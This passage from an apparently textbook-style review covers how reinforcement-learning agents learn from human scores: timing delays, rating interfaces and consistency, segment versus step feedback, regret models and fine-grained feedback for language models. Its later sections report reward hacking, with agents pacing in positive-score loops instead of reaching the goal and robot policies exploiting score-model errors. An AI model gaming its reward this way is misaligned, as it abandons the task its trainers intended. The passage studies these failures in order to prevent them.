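The researchers compared two delay distributions. The first, a gamma distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, puts most of the credit on steps from the last second and under 2% on steps more than two seconds old. The second spreads the credit evenly from 0.28 to 4 seconds, which puts about 54% on steps more than two seconds old. Agents learned better with the even spread, although only nine trainers used one distribution and eight used the other.

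At about 20 steps per second, the wider window covers roughly 75 steps, most of which have no effect on the pins. This probably does little harm in Bowling, where a few actions decide each throw. But in a task where good and bad steps alternate quickly, the same window would give both nearly the same label.

### Keys, sliders, ratings and curves

The choice of input affects both how much a trainer can express and how hard it is to match her score to a step.

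| Input | Possible scores | When the person gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | −1 or +1 | At any moment while the agent acts |
| Repeated presses | The sum of the presses | At any moment while the agent acts |
| Labelled slider | −50 to 50 | After each step, while the agent waits |
| Numerical rating | 0 to 10 | After each short clip |
| Mouse position | −1 to 1 | Continuously while the agent acts |
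| Drawn curve | 0 to 1 for each frame | Afterwards, on a recording |

Keys are quick to use and make it clear which scores are praise, but every press counts the same. TAMER and COACH let the trainer show stronger approval by pressing several times, and they add up the presses. On a fast robot this confuses strength with timing, because the first and last of three presses made within half a second can refer to actions about 15 steps apart.

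If the agent waits for a score after each step, the program can match each score to its step. The virtual dog from MacGlashan's experiment did this, standing still after each step until the person had moved the slider. A robot usually can't stop to wait in the middle of a movement, but people can score a recording of it afterwards.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced reward sketching in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). They asked people to draw a curve under a video of a robot arm, showing how close the robot was to finishing its task. The interface displayed the frame at the cursor's position, so each point on the curve corresponded to a known moment in the video. One person could score hundreds of frames per minute.

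The annotators largely agreed about which moments in a recording were better, but they often used different parts of the scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their score model mainly on the order of the frames. For two frames $x$ and $y$ from the same recording, if the curve is more than 0.2 higher at $y$, the model incurs the penalty

$$\max\{0,\; \hat{r}(x) - \hat{r}(y) + 0.1\}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the model's prediction. The penalty disappears once the model rates $y$ at least 0.1 above $x$. If one person draws 0.3 and 0.6 for two frames and another draws 0.5 and 0.8, the model learns the same thing from both. A second penalty teaches it which frames show the finished task. It pushes predictions to at least 0.9 for frames that the annotator drew above 0.85, and to at most 0.7 for frames below that.

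The trained model then scored the rest of the robot's recordings, an archive of more than 400 hours. Early versions gave high scores to some unwanted behaviour, and the robot's policies exploited this. Annotators sketched recordings of that behaviour to correct the model, and usually needed two or three rounds. Cabi and colleagues say sketching suits tasks where people can reliably tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. It would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same positions, or for tasks where the right speed varies.

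### The same clip scored twice

A wider scale can carry more information, but people may not use it consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with a robot arm that tried to press a green button. They cut recordings of the robot into three-second clips, each showing one action, and recruited 90 people online to judge 200 clips. Half chose "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10.

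The second hundred clips were copies of the first hundred. The researchers didn't tell the participants, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice. The clips came from six attempts, three of which succeeded.

| Scores that count as agreeing | Agreement with own earlier score | Agreement if every answer were random |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice of good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
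| Same number from 0 to 10 | 25.2% | 9% |
| Numbers within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Numbers within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column shows how often a rater would be consistent by chance if they picked every answer with equal probability. Real scores cluster, so the true chance levels would be somewhat higher. People rarely repeated their exact number, but they came within two points of it about as often as people choosing between good and bad repeated their choice. The two-point allowance doesn't fully explain this, since a random rater would land within two points less often than they would repeat a choice between good and bad.

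Scores also drifted. The average changed noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 people, and more than half became more generous. After a correction for multiple tests, the change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 people who chose good or bad and 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. People adjust their scores to an agent's progress, as the virtual-dog experiment showed. Here the robot did exactly the same things in both halves, so some of the drift must have come from the scorers, who may have become used to the task or the scale.

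Scores differed even more between people. On average, the scores of someone who gave numbers differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for people who rated steps as good or bad. The whole session took about 30 minutes with numbers and 29 with good and bad. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of score in how closely they tracked action values, action rankings and advantages.

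### Correcting a generous scorer

If someone gives 6 to bad actions and 9 to good ones, subtracting 5, the middle of the scale, turns these scores into +1 and +4, so the bad actions still get positive scores. A TAMER agent that predicts zero for actions it hasn't tried may then stick with a bad action, because +1 is higher than zero.

Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY, divides each person's scores separately into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, then adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. If the groups overlap too much, it moves extreme scores between them. It then replaces the new score with a positive or negative number whose size reflects how clearly the score belongs to its group. The generous scorer's 6 becomes negative, as she probably intended.

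To test this, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's scores and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The total reward for an attempt could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on ratings of good and bad, and 5.1 more than those trained on numbers with 5 subtracted. Two simpler ways of dividing the numbers into good and bad also did worse than STEADY.

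These results suggest that much of the apparent noise in ratings comes from how people use the scale, and that software can partly correct for this. But STEADY assumes that the early scores include both good and bad behaviour. If the first 20 steps were all good, it would still label those with below-average scores as bad. The test also used only one simple task, and different people gave the two kinds of score.

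### Steps that nobody scored

Even attentive trainers leave most steps unscored. The Bowling trainers gave about one score for every 25 steps. A score model predicts the missing scores from features that similar situations share, so a score for one step also changes the predictions for others. In the grid world, each cell had its own feature, which overlapped slightly with those of neighbouring cells, so a score mainly affected the prediction for the cell where the agent had been.

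Deep TAMER took the two latest screens as input, 51,200 pixel values in all, and no trainer could score enough screens to teach a network which features of an image matter. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained a network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them, which required no human scores. They then used the scores to train only a small network that took the 100 numbers and predicted a score for each of the four actions. The program also stored every score with the steps it probably referred to and trained on samples of these every ten steps, so it learned from each score many times.

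Deep TAMER also changed the learning rule. The 2009 version of TAMER compared the trainer's score with a weighted average of its predictions for the steps in the window. Suppose two steps have credits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the model predicts 2.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The weighted average is 1, so a score of +1 changes nothing. Deep TAMER compares the score with each prediction separately and moves both towards 1, each at a rate that depends on that step's credit.

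Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play Bowling, after a ten-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Nine other people used the original TAMER, whose simpler model failed to learn a useful policy from the same images. The results show that people can teach a game they play badly, but Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling.

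### What silence means

A program also needs a rule for when no score arrives. COACH and the 2009 version of TAMER ignore silence. Knox and Stone updated the model at every step in their grid-world experiment, even when the trainer hadn't pressed a key, which amounts to treating silence as a score of zero.

Counting silence as a score of zero can undo earlier teaching. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a separate prediction for each step, every silent visit reduces the prediction by a fifth, so only about a third remains after five visits. A prediction of −1 fades just as fast, so an action the trainer punished can become acceptable again if she stops responding to it. But a trainer who expects silence to mean "neither good nor bad" would find this version easier to use.

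### Scoring every step with a mouse

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) avoided gaps in feedback by recording a score at every step. The trainer hovers the mouse over a scale, and the program records its position as a number from −1 to 1. She doesn't have to press a key for each judgement, but if her attention wanders, the resting mouse continues to produce scores.

GUIDE shifts all scores back by a fixed delay, which is two seconds for a version of Bowling and one second for two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure the agent searches a partly visible maze, and in Hide-and-Seek it has to catch another player. Zhang and colleagues chose the delays in preliminary tests on themselves. Trainers with faster reflexes tended to produce better Hide-and-Seek agents, and the researchers attribute this to those trainers' scores matching the right steps more closely.

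The program adds each score to the game's own reward while training a neural network to predict the scores. Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks trained agents for ten minutes, and then the network supplied the scores for another ten.

In the two maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without a trainer. Averaged over all 50 trainers, their success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than those of an updated Deep TAMER. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mouse, because GUIDE's agents also learned from the game's reward, and Deep TAMER's learned only from human scores. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

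Results also varied with the trainer. Before the training, everyone took tests of reflexes, spatial reasoning and similar skills, and the 15 people who scored highest trained better agents than the group as a whole.

### Comparing scores given close together

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the scores from these 50 trainers, which they describe as five minutes of scoring per person for Bowling and ten for each maze game. They found pairs of moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart, and the trainer had often scored them very differently. Drifting standards, momentary inattention, or a reasonable response to the agent's progress would each explain this. In all three cases, a model trained to predict the exact scores gets contradictory labels.

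Their solution is to compare only scores given within the same five seconds. Each window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs. The program assumes that the trainer preferred the behaviour with the higher score, or had no preference if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range. It then fits a new score model $\hat{r}$ in which the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

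$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(A)}}{e^{\hat{r}(A)} + e^{\hat{r}(B)}}$$

Suppose a trainer gives two kinds of behaviour scores of 0.6 and 0.2 early on, then 0.1 and −0.3 later, when she expects more. The scores conflict, but she prefers the first kind of behaviour both times.

Ji and Chen used the new models to continue training from where the trainers had stopped, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. With the 15 trainers who had done best on the tests, the agents outperformed GUIDE's in all three games. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby scores can compensate for a gradual change in a trainer's standards, but not for careless scoring from one second to the next.

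To reduce the effect of careless trainers, the researchers had the 50 individual models vote on each pair and trained another model on the vote shares. This version did best overall, and in both maze games its agents outperformed those trained on a detailed reward written by experts. It also performed about as well with all 50 trainers as with the best 15.

The voting method uses far more human scoring than an individual model, about 500 minutes for a maze game instead of ten. Ji and Chen therefore also trained a single model on everyone's pooled data. Pooling worked better than voting in Bowling but not in the maze games, so voting's advantage there doesn't come just from having more scores. Learning each person's standards separately before combining their judgements seems to help in the maze games.

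## Scoring a step, a segment or a whole trajectory

A trainer also has to decide how much behaviour each score should cover. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the options as a spectrum. The owner of a household robot could score each action in an app, praise the way it folded one shirt, or rate a whole day's laundry. She could also comment on its behaviour in general, for example by telling it never to fold shirts because they go on hangers.

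Finer scores locate a mistake more precisely. However, they take more judgements, suffer more from timing mistakes and give the judge less context.

### One error in twelve steps

Suppose an agent takes 12 steps, and all are harmless except step 7, which does damage worth −3. A trainer who scores every step gives −3 to step 7 and 0 to the rest. If she scores four steps at a time, she gives −3 to the segment that contains steps 5 to 8. That score doesn't identify the harmful step, so the simplest rule is to divide it equally, which gives each of the four steps −0.75. If she gives the whole trajectory a single score of −3, the same rule gives each step −0.25.

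| What she scores | Judgements needed | Score for step 7 | Scores for the other steps | Blame on harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 12 | −3 | 0 | 0% |
| Segments of four steps | 3 | −0.75 | −0.75 for steps 5, 6 and 8, and 0 for the rest | 75% |
| The whole trajectory | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 92% |

Suppose the program attaches her score one step too late, as can easily happen when she reacts slowly. With step scoring, step 8 gets −3 and step 7 gets 0, so the agent learns to avoid a harmless action and keeps the harmful one. Nothing changes with four-step segments, because steps 7 and 8 are in the same segment, or with a trajectory score. But segments only protect against delays away from their edges. If the error had been at step 8, the same delay would have moved all the blame to steps 9 to 12.

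The agent can still locate the error from coarse scores if it makes enough different attempts. If a second attempt differs only at step 7 and gets a score of 0, the difference of 3 must come from that step. A program can make many such comparisons at once by looking for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. This fails if two steps always occur together, because the totals then don't show how much each step contributed.

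The effect of a coarse score also depends on the learner. An agent like TAMER, which chooses actions by predicted score alone, judges each step by its own score in the table. An agent that maximises return also counts later scores. With $\gamma = 1$, steps 1 to 6 have a return of −3 even under perfect step scoring, because the error comes after them. Subtracting the state value removes this blame, since an agent that usually makes the error already expects −3 from those earlier states. Step scoring correctly gives steps 8 to 12 a return of 0, whereas the divided trajectory score gives step 8 a return of −1.25.

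### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues compared different clip lengths in 2017. Their clips for simulated robots lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and their Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano's team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as they did, but used less than ten times as much human time.

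The researchers found that people who watched a very short clip needed a while just to understand the situation, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, the time needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. They chose the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held. The score model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame.

On the robot tasks, they also tried replacing clips with single frames, and the agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons (700). A program that knew the true reward made these comparisons, so the likely cause is that single frames provide less information about the reward, rather than that they confuse people. People may also lack the context to judge a short clip. In the game Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips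 of the game were hard to judge.

Another test replaced comparisons with absolute scores. The program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the score model learned to predict that total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. Neither method was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Because the scores contained no human error, the test shows that even perfect scores can be hard to learn from, but it doesn't measure how well people score clips.

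These experiments support using short clips in practice, but they don't establish a general rule. *SP3O* (2026), a paper about learning from segment comparisons, points out that researchers who use such comparisons haven't given a theoretical justification for choosing segments over full trajectories.

### What happens in a clip and where it ends

To learn from judgements of segments, a program needs an assumption about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The probability of choosing a clip then follows the same formula as in Pref-GUIDE, with partial returns as the scores. The researchers encouraged contractors to judge this way by telling them to consider only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. Yet in the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to reward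 any progress towards passing another car. This helped the agents do better than agents that learned from the game's own score with a similar algorithm.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the state in which a clip ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because it ends before the crash and the scrape reduces the reward in the second, but most people would probably prefer the second.

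Their alternative is regret, which measures how much a clip reduces the return the agent could have achieved. If every action has a certain result and $\gamma = 1$, the formula is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the clip, $R$ is its partial return, and $V^*$ is the value of a state for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. In a version of the corridor where every step gives a reward of −1, $V^*$ is −3, −2 and −1 for cells 1, 2 and 3. The agent starts in cell 2, and each clip shows one step.

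| Step | Partial return | Value of the cell where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to cell 3 | −1 | −1 | $-2 - (-1 - 1) = 0$ |
| Left, to cell 1 | −1 | −3 | $-2 - (-1 - 3) = 2$ |

Someone who judged by partial return would be indifferent between these steps, although one leads to the goal and the other leads away from it. When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of the actions' optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

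$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The optimal advantage $A^*$ compares an action with the best one available, while COACH compares it with the agent's current policy. A bet worth taking has zero regret even if the agent loses it.

To test both ideas, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the cost slightly. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed data from people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

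Regret predicted these judgements better than partial return did. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. This is roughly equivalent to assigning probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% to the choice the person made, so neither model predicted individual choices well. But the end state clearly mattered, since among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the agent's position more.

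With about 18 to 90 judgements, agents reached near-optimal play more often if the program assumed regret rather than partial return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal play. The researchers had collected some of the judgements specifically to help partial return, and without those it led to a policy worse than choosing actions at random.

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes people can recognise good decisions. Participants in the delivery game knew all the rewards and had practised the task. A trainer who doesn't know the best way to do a task can still see whether something bad happens in a clip, but may misjudge how promising its final state is.

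The disagreement between regret and partial return matters most for short segments. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of a task without chance events, there are no later rewards to consider, and both measures give the same ranking. At the other extreme, the partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward. Comparing steps this way gives no information about the discount factor, so it can't show how the person would weigh a small reward now against a larger one later.

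### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The score model then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the program uses as a reward.

With a perfect model, this would do no harm. The best action in each state has an optimal advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages. The highest return is therefore 0, and the agent can only get it by choosing the best action every time, whatever the discount factor. It doesn't need to add up rewards, because picking the action with the highest advantage in each state gives the same result.

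A model's errors can matter if the agent adds up the values. Suppose the model gives the best action in each of two neighbouring states +0.1 instead of 0, and these actions lead back and forth between the states. The agent can then accumulate a positive total by repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the highest total available from such loops. They recommend using the learned values only to compare actions in the current state, which gives the agent no incentive to collect that total.

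They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers often train a score model on people's comparisons of replies and then optimise each reply without counting the scores of later replies. This would be short-sighted if the scores were rewards, but it makes more sense if people have already considered where a reply will lead the conversation.

However, neither model can explain the virtual-dog experiment, because partial return and regret both give a step a fixed value in a given state, while people's scores for the same step changed with the dog's history. Side-by-side comparisons may avoid part of this problem, for the same reason that comparing nearby scores helped in Pref-GUIDE.

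### When more segments help

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analysed how the number of segments affects learning. Each trajectory in their model has $H$ steps, which they divide into $m$ segments of equal length. They consider two types of feedback. Sum feedback gives the agent a number for a segment's total reward. Binary feedback gives it only a good or bad verdict, with a probability that depends on the total reward $R$:

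$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}$$

They measure how much reward the agent loses during learning compared with an agent that already knows the best policy. With binary feedback, their limits on this loss contain the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can have. The factor appears in both the upper and the lower limit, so a better algorithm can't remove the exponential dependence altogether.

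This happens because the probability curve flattens for large totals. Suppose each step in a 12-step trajectory normally earns 1 and a mistake earns 0.

| Segments | Steps in each | Factor | Chance of "good" with no mistake | Chance of "good" with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 403 | 99.9994% | 99.9983% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.4 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.6 | 73.1% | 50% |

If the agent gets one verdict on the whole trajectory, the mistake changes the chance of "good" by about one in 100,000, and detecting that change would take an enormous number of attempts. With a verdict on each step, the mistake lowers the chance from 73.1% to 50%, a drop the agent can detect after a few dozen verdicts.

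Sum feedback doesn't have this problem, because a mistake reduces the total by 1 whether the segment is long or short. Du and colleagues found that dividing the trajectory into more segments hardly helps with sum feedback, and their limits don't depend on $m$ apart from logarithmic factors. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to tasks with too many states to list separately, where the program describes each state and action by a set of features. The exponential factor for binary feedback remains. If the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, the added difficulty grows only polynomially.

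Human ratings probably fall between these two types. A score from 0 to 10 contains more information than a verdict, but a trainer who has given one long trajectory a 10 can't give a better one a higher score. Ratings of long trajectories may therefore behave more like verdicts, which is a reason to score shorter pieces.

The theory leaves out several drawbacks of scoring shorter segments. Its limits apply to the number of attempts the agent makes, not the trainer's time, though scoring 12 steps takes more work than scoring one trajectory. They also assume that feedback depends only on the reward inside the segment, which Knox and colleagues dispute. Real trainers change their standards, get tired and react late. In theory, binary feedback is most informative when each segment is a single step, but timing mistakes also do the most damage at that length. Du and colleagues leave open how best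 to divide a trajectory into segments of unequal length, which a trainer might prefer if a task has natural stages.

### When a judgement of the outcome is enough

In work on language models, process supervision means scoring each step, and outcome supervision means scoring only the final result. Outcome supervision looks much harder to learn from. For example, a task with 12 steps and two options at each step has only 24 options to evaluate one by one, but 4,096 possible trajectories.

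Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. They conclude that if systems trained on outcomes do worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the labels.

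A polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 12-step task would need 144 times as much data. The result is compatible with the exponential factor in Du's analysis if an outcome label reports the trajectory's total reward, as sum feedback does. Du's exponential factor comes from reducing that total to a single unreliable verdict per trajectory.

The main assumption is coverage, roughly that the data already include the situations and actions a good policy would produce. The theorem therefore doesn't address exploration. When a beginner fails every attempt, the outcome labels are all the same and don't distinguish the attempts that came closest to success, but a trainer who scores steps can praise the first correct move. The theorem also covers only how much data a learner needs, not how often people mislabel steps or outcomes.

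Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show how to derive step scores from outcomes. If a program can check final answers, or can continue an attempt from any point, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. Suppose a program completes a half-finished solution many times and succeeds in 60% of cases, but succeeds in 20% when it starts one step later. That step's score is the difference, −0.4. This method replaces human step scores with repeated computation, and it only works for tasks where a program can recognise success.

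### What counts as a step in text

A robot takes a step each time it chooses an action, but text can be divided into steps in many ways. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and few people could sensibly score each one. Researchers usually treat each line of a mathematical solution as a step, but an ordinary prose answer has no such obvious units.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, chose which units of text to score based on what people could agree about. Paid workers marked errors in a model's answers to factual questions, using passages that contained the relevant information. Two people marked each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unsupported claim. They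 also agreed reasonably well on whether part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

Wu and colleagues therefore used a different unit for each type of error and trained a separate score model for each.

| Error | Unit | Score from the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
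| False or unsupported claim | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A number that is higher for more complete answers | 0.3 |

The program attaches each score to the last token of the text it rates. Suppose the first part of a sentence is irrelevant, and the second and final part is relevant but makes a false claim. The language model gets −0.3 at the end of the first part. At the end of the second, it gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false claim, or −0.2 in total. The trained models produce these scores, since people marked only the answers that the researchers had collected beforehand.

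For comparison, the same workers chose the better answer from each of several pairs, and the researchers trained another language model on a single overall score learned from these choices. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in six pairs. The equal times therefore don't show that marking errors in an answer is as quick as judging it as a whole.

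People then evaluated answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on separate error scores made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than the model trained on overall scores. Overall, people preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. One reason may be that overall quality was harder to predict. The model that scored overall quality picked the answer people preferred only 57.2% of the time, while the model that scored missing information was right in 70.9% of its comparisons.

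The new scores in this experiment covered shorter pieces of text and also separated different types of error, so the advantage may have come from either change. A second experiment, on toxic language, isolated the effect of shorter pieces, though a program called Perspective supplied the scores instead of people. Wu and colleagues trained one language model on a score for its whole text and another on the change in toxicity after each sentence. If the toxicity rating starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.6 after the second, and stays there after the third, the three sentences get −0.1, −0.5 and 0. The whole-text score would be $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

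The sentence scores add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two methods differ mainly in where in the text they apply the penalty. The researchers generated four texts for each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.130 after training on whole-text scores and 0.081 after training on sentence scores. Sentence scoring also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. The texts had at most 48 tokens. Perspective supplied both the training scores and the final ratings, so the result doesn't show how people would have judged the texts.

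Some faults, such as a missing fact, aren't in any particular step or sentence, so Wu and colleagues scored completeness over the whole answer. When they removed that score and kept the other two, the language model's answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

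## Why agents trained on approval can avoid the goal

Even if a program attaches every score to the right step, an agent that adds up its scores can get stuck in a positive circuit, a loop whose scores total more than zero. The agent can keep raising its total by repeating the loop for as long as the attempt lasts, whereas reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the scores.

### Pacing in front of the goal

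In the corridor, an agent in cell 3 is next to the goal. If it steps right, it gets +1 and the attempt ends. It can also step back to cell 2 for −0.5 and return to cell 3 for +1. If it paces like this forever, its return is

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = (\gamma - 0.5)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Pacing is better than finishing if its return is more than 1, which happens when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82. The threshold is the same for a single round trip, because the agent earns $\gamma - 0.5$ from the trip but delays the final +1 by two steps, which reduces its value by $1-\gamma^2$. If one trip is worth making, so is the next, and the agent never enters the goal.

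The trainer might try to fix this by giving a bigger score for entering the goal. Raising it from 1 to 5 moves the threshold to about 0.95.

| Discount factor | Return from pacing forever | If entering the goal earns 1 | If entering the goal earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Enters | Enters |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | Enters | Enters |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | Paces | Enters |
| 0.95 | 4.62 | Paces | Enters |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | Paces | Paces |
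| 1 | No limit | Paces | Paces |

At $\gamma = 1$ no finite score is enough, because the agent gains another 0.5 from every round trip and loses nothing by waiting. The same happens with larger circuits and in other tasks where each extra step can earn a positive score, such as writing a solution, which a language model can pad with more lines.

A harsher penalty works better in the corridor. If the trainer gives −1 for each step away from the goal, a round trip earns $\gamma - 1$, which is never positive. But a larger task has many possible circuits, and she would have to make sure that none has a positive total. Knox and Stone suspect that scoring this way would be very unnatural. They also calculate that at $\gamma = 0.99$, a circuit that earns 0.5 per step on average is worth about 50. A trainer whose key gives +1 would have to press it around 50 times at the goal to match that.

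### More praise than punishment

People usually praise an agent more than they punish it. If they did both about equally, positive circuits would be rare. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, 16 of 18 players gave more positive than negative scores in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over the whole study, about 70% of the scores were positive.

Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own records of 27 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught them Mountain Car. The positive scores added up to more than the negative ones for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the totals were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

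A positive total makes a circuit likely but doesn't prove that one exists. A long walk around a small grid consists mostly of loops, so if the scores for the whole walk add up to far more than zero, the scores for at least one loop probably add up to more than zero too.

People may score this way because they expect the learner to treat praise as a message, as the experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest.

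### Nineteen trainers' models at fifteen discount factors

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested how much the discount factor matters when an agent treats human scores as reward. For each of 19 people who had scored TAMER agents in Mountain Car, they trained a model to predict that person's scores. Each model then supplied the reward for a new agent, with no person involved. They repeated this with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1.

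Each agent made 4,000 attempts to drive the car up the hill, and the program stopped an attempt after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. Knox and Stone measured performance over the last 500 attempts. At $\gamma = 1$, the agents used the full 400 steps every time with all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they got the same result with 18 of the 19.

These agents did learn from the scores. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, although it no longer reached the goal. Many of the agents at $\gamma = 1$ drove well at first, then quickly got worse as they kept learning. The researchers watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same circuit.

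One important weakness of the test is that the trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the immediate score. People adapt their teaching to the learner, so someone teaching an agent that also considered future scores might have noticed it circling and scored it differently.

### Training a far-sighted agent live

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. It took place in the 30-state grid world, where the shortest route to the goal was 19 steps. The researchers recruited people online, told them to teach a robot to find water as fast as possible, and let them choose how to score it. Training ended once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

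After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor $\gamma$ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. Agents at $\gamma = 0$ reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents at $\gamma = 0.9$ or $\gamma = 1$. The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ wasn't significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

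At each discount factor, every trainer whose agent never reached the goal had given a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any trainer whose agent did. The ratio that divided the two groups fell as the discount factor rose. We would expect this pattern if the agents were moving in circuits to collect praise, but not if praise simply measured how well they were doing.

Trainers adapted to some extent. At $\gamma = 0$ all gave more praise than punishment, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ and above most gave more punishment. One man who trained an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that the agent barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

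This adaptation was rarely enough to remove the circuits. Because the grid had so few states, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's final score model for every possible loop, and they found a positive circuit in 35 of the 42 models. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished their agents had still created one, since a few praised steps in the wrong place are enough. The seven models without a circuit all came from people who had given less than 0.63 points of praise for each point of punishment. (Knox and Stone's 2013 paper puts the share of trainers with a circuit at 66.7%, but that figure matches the share who gave mostly praise. Their later journal article again reports 35 of 42.)

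### Why not give only negative scores

If every step gets a negative score, an agent that maximizes its return will take the shortest path to the end of the episode. In the corridor, with a score of −1 per step and $\gamma = 1$, walking straight to the goal gives a return of −3, and any detour lowers the return. Programmers often write rewards this way, and a program could convert a trainer's scores to this form by subtracting a constant from each.

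Knox and Stone reject this solution because it works only if every way of ending the task is a success. Suppose the corridor also had a pit one step from the start, and falling in ended the attempt. With −1 for every step, the agent would jump into the pit, because its total reward would be −1 instead of −3. The designer would have to know in advance which endings the trainer wants, but human scores are meant to let the trainer decide that.

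### Making the goal a way back to the start

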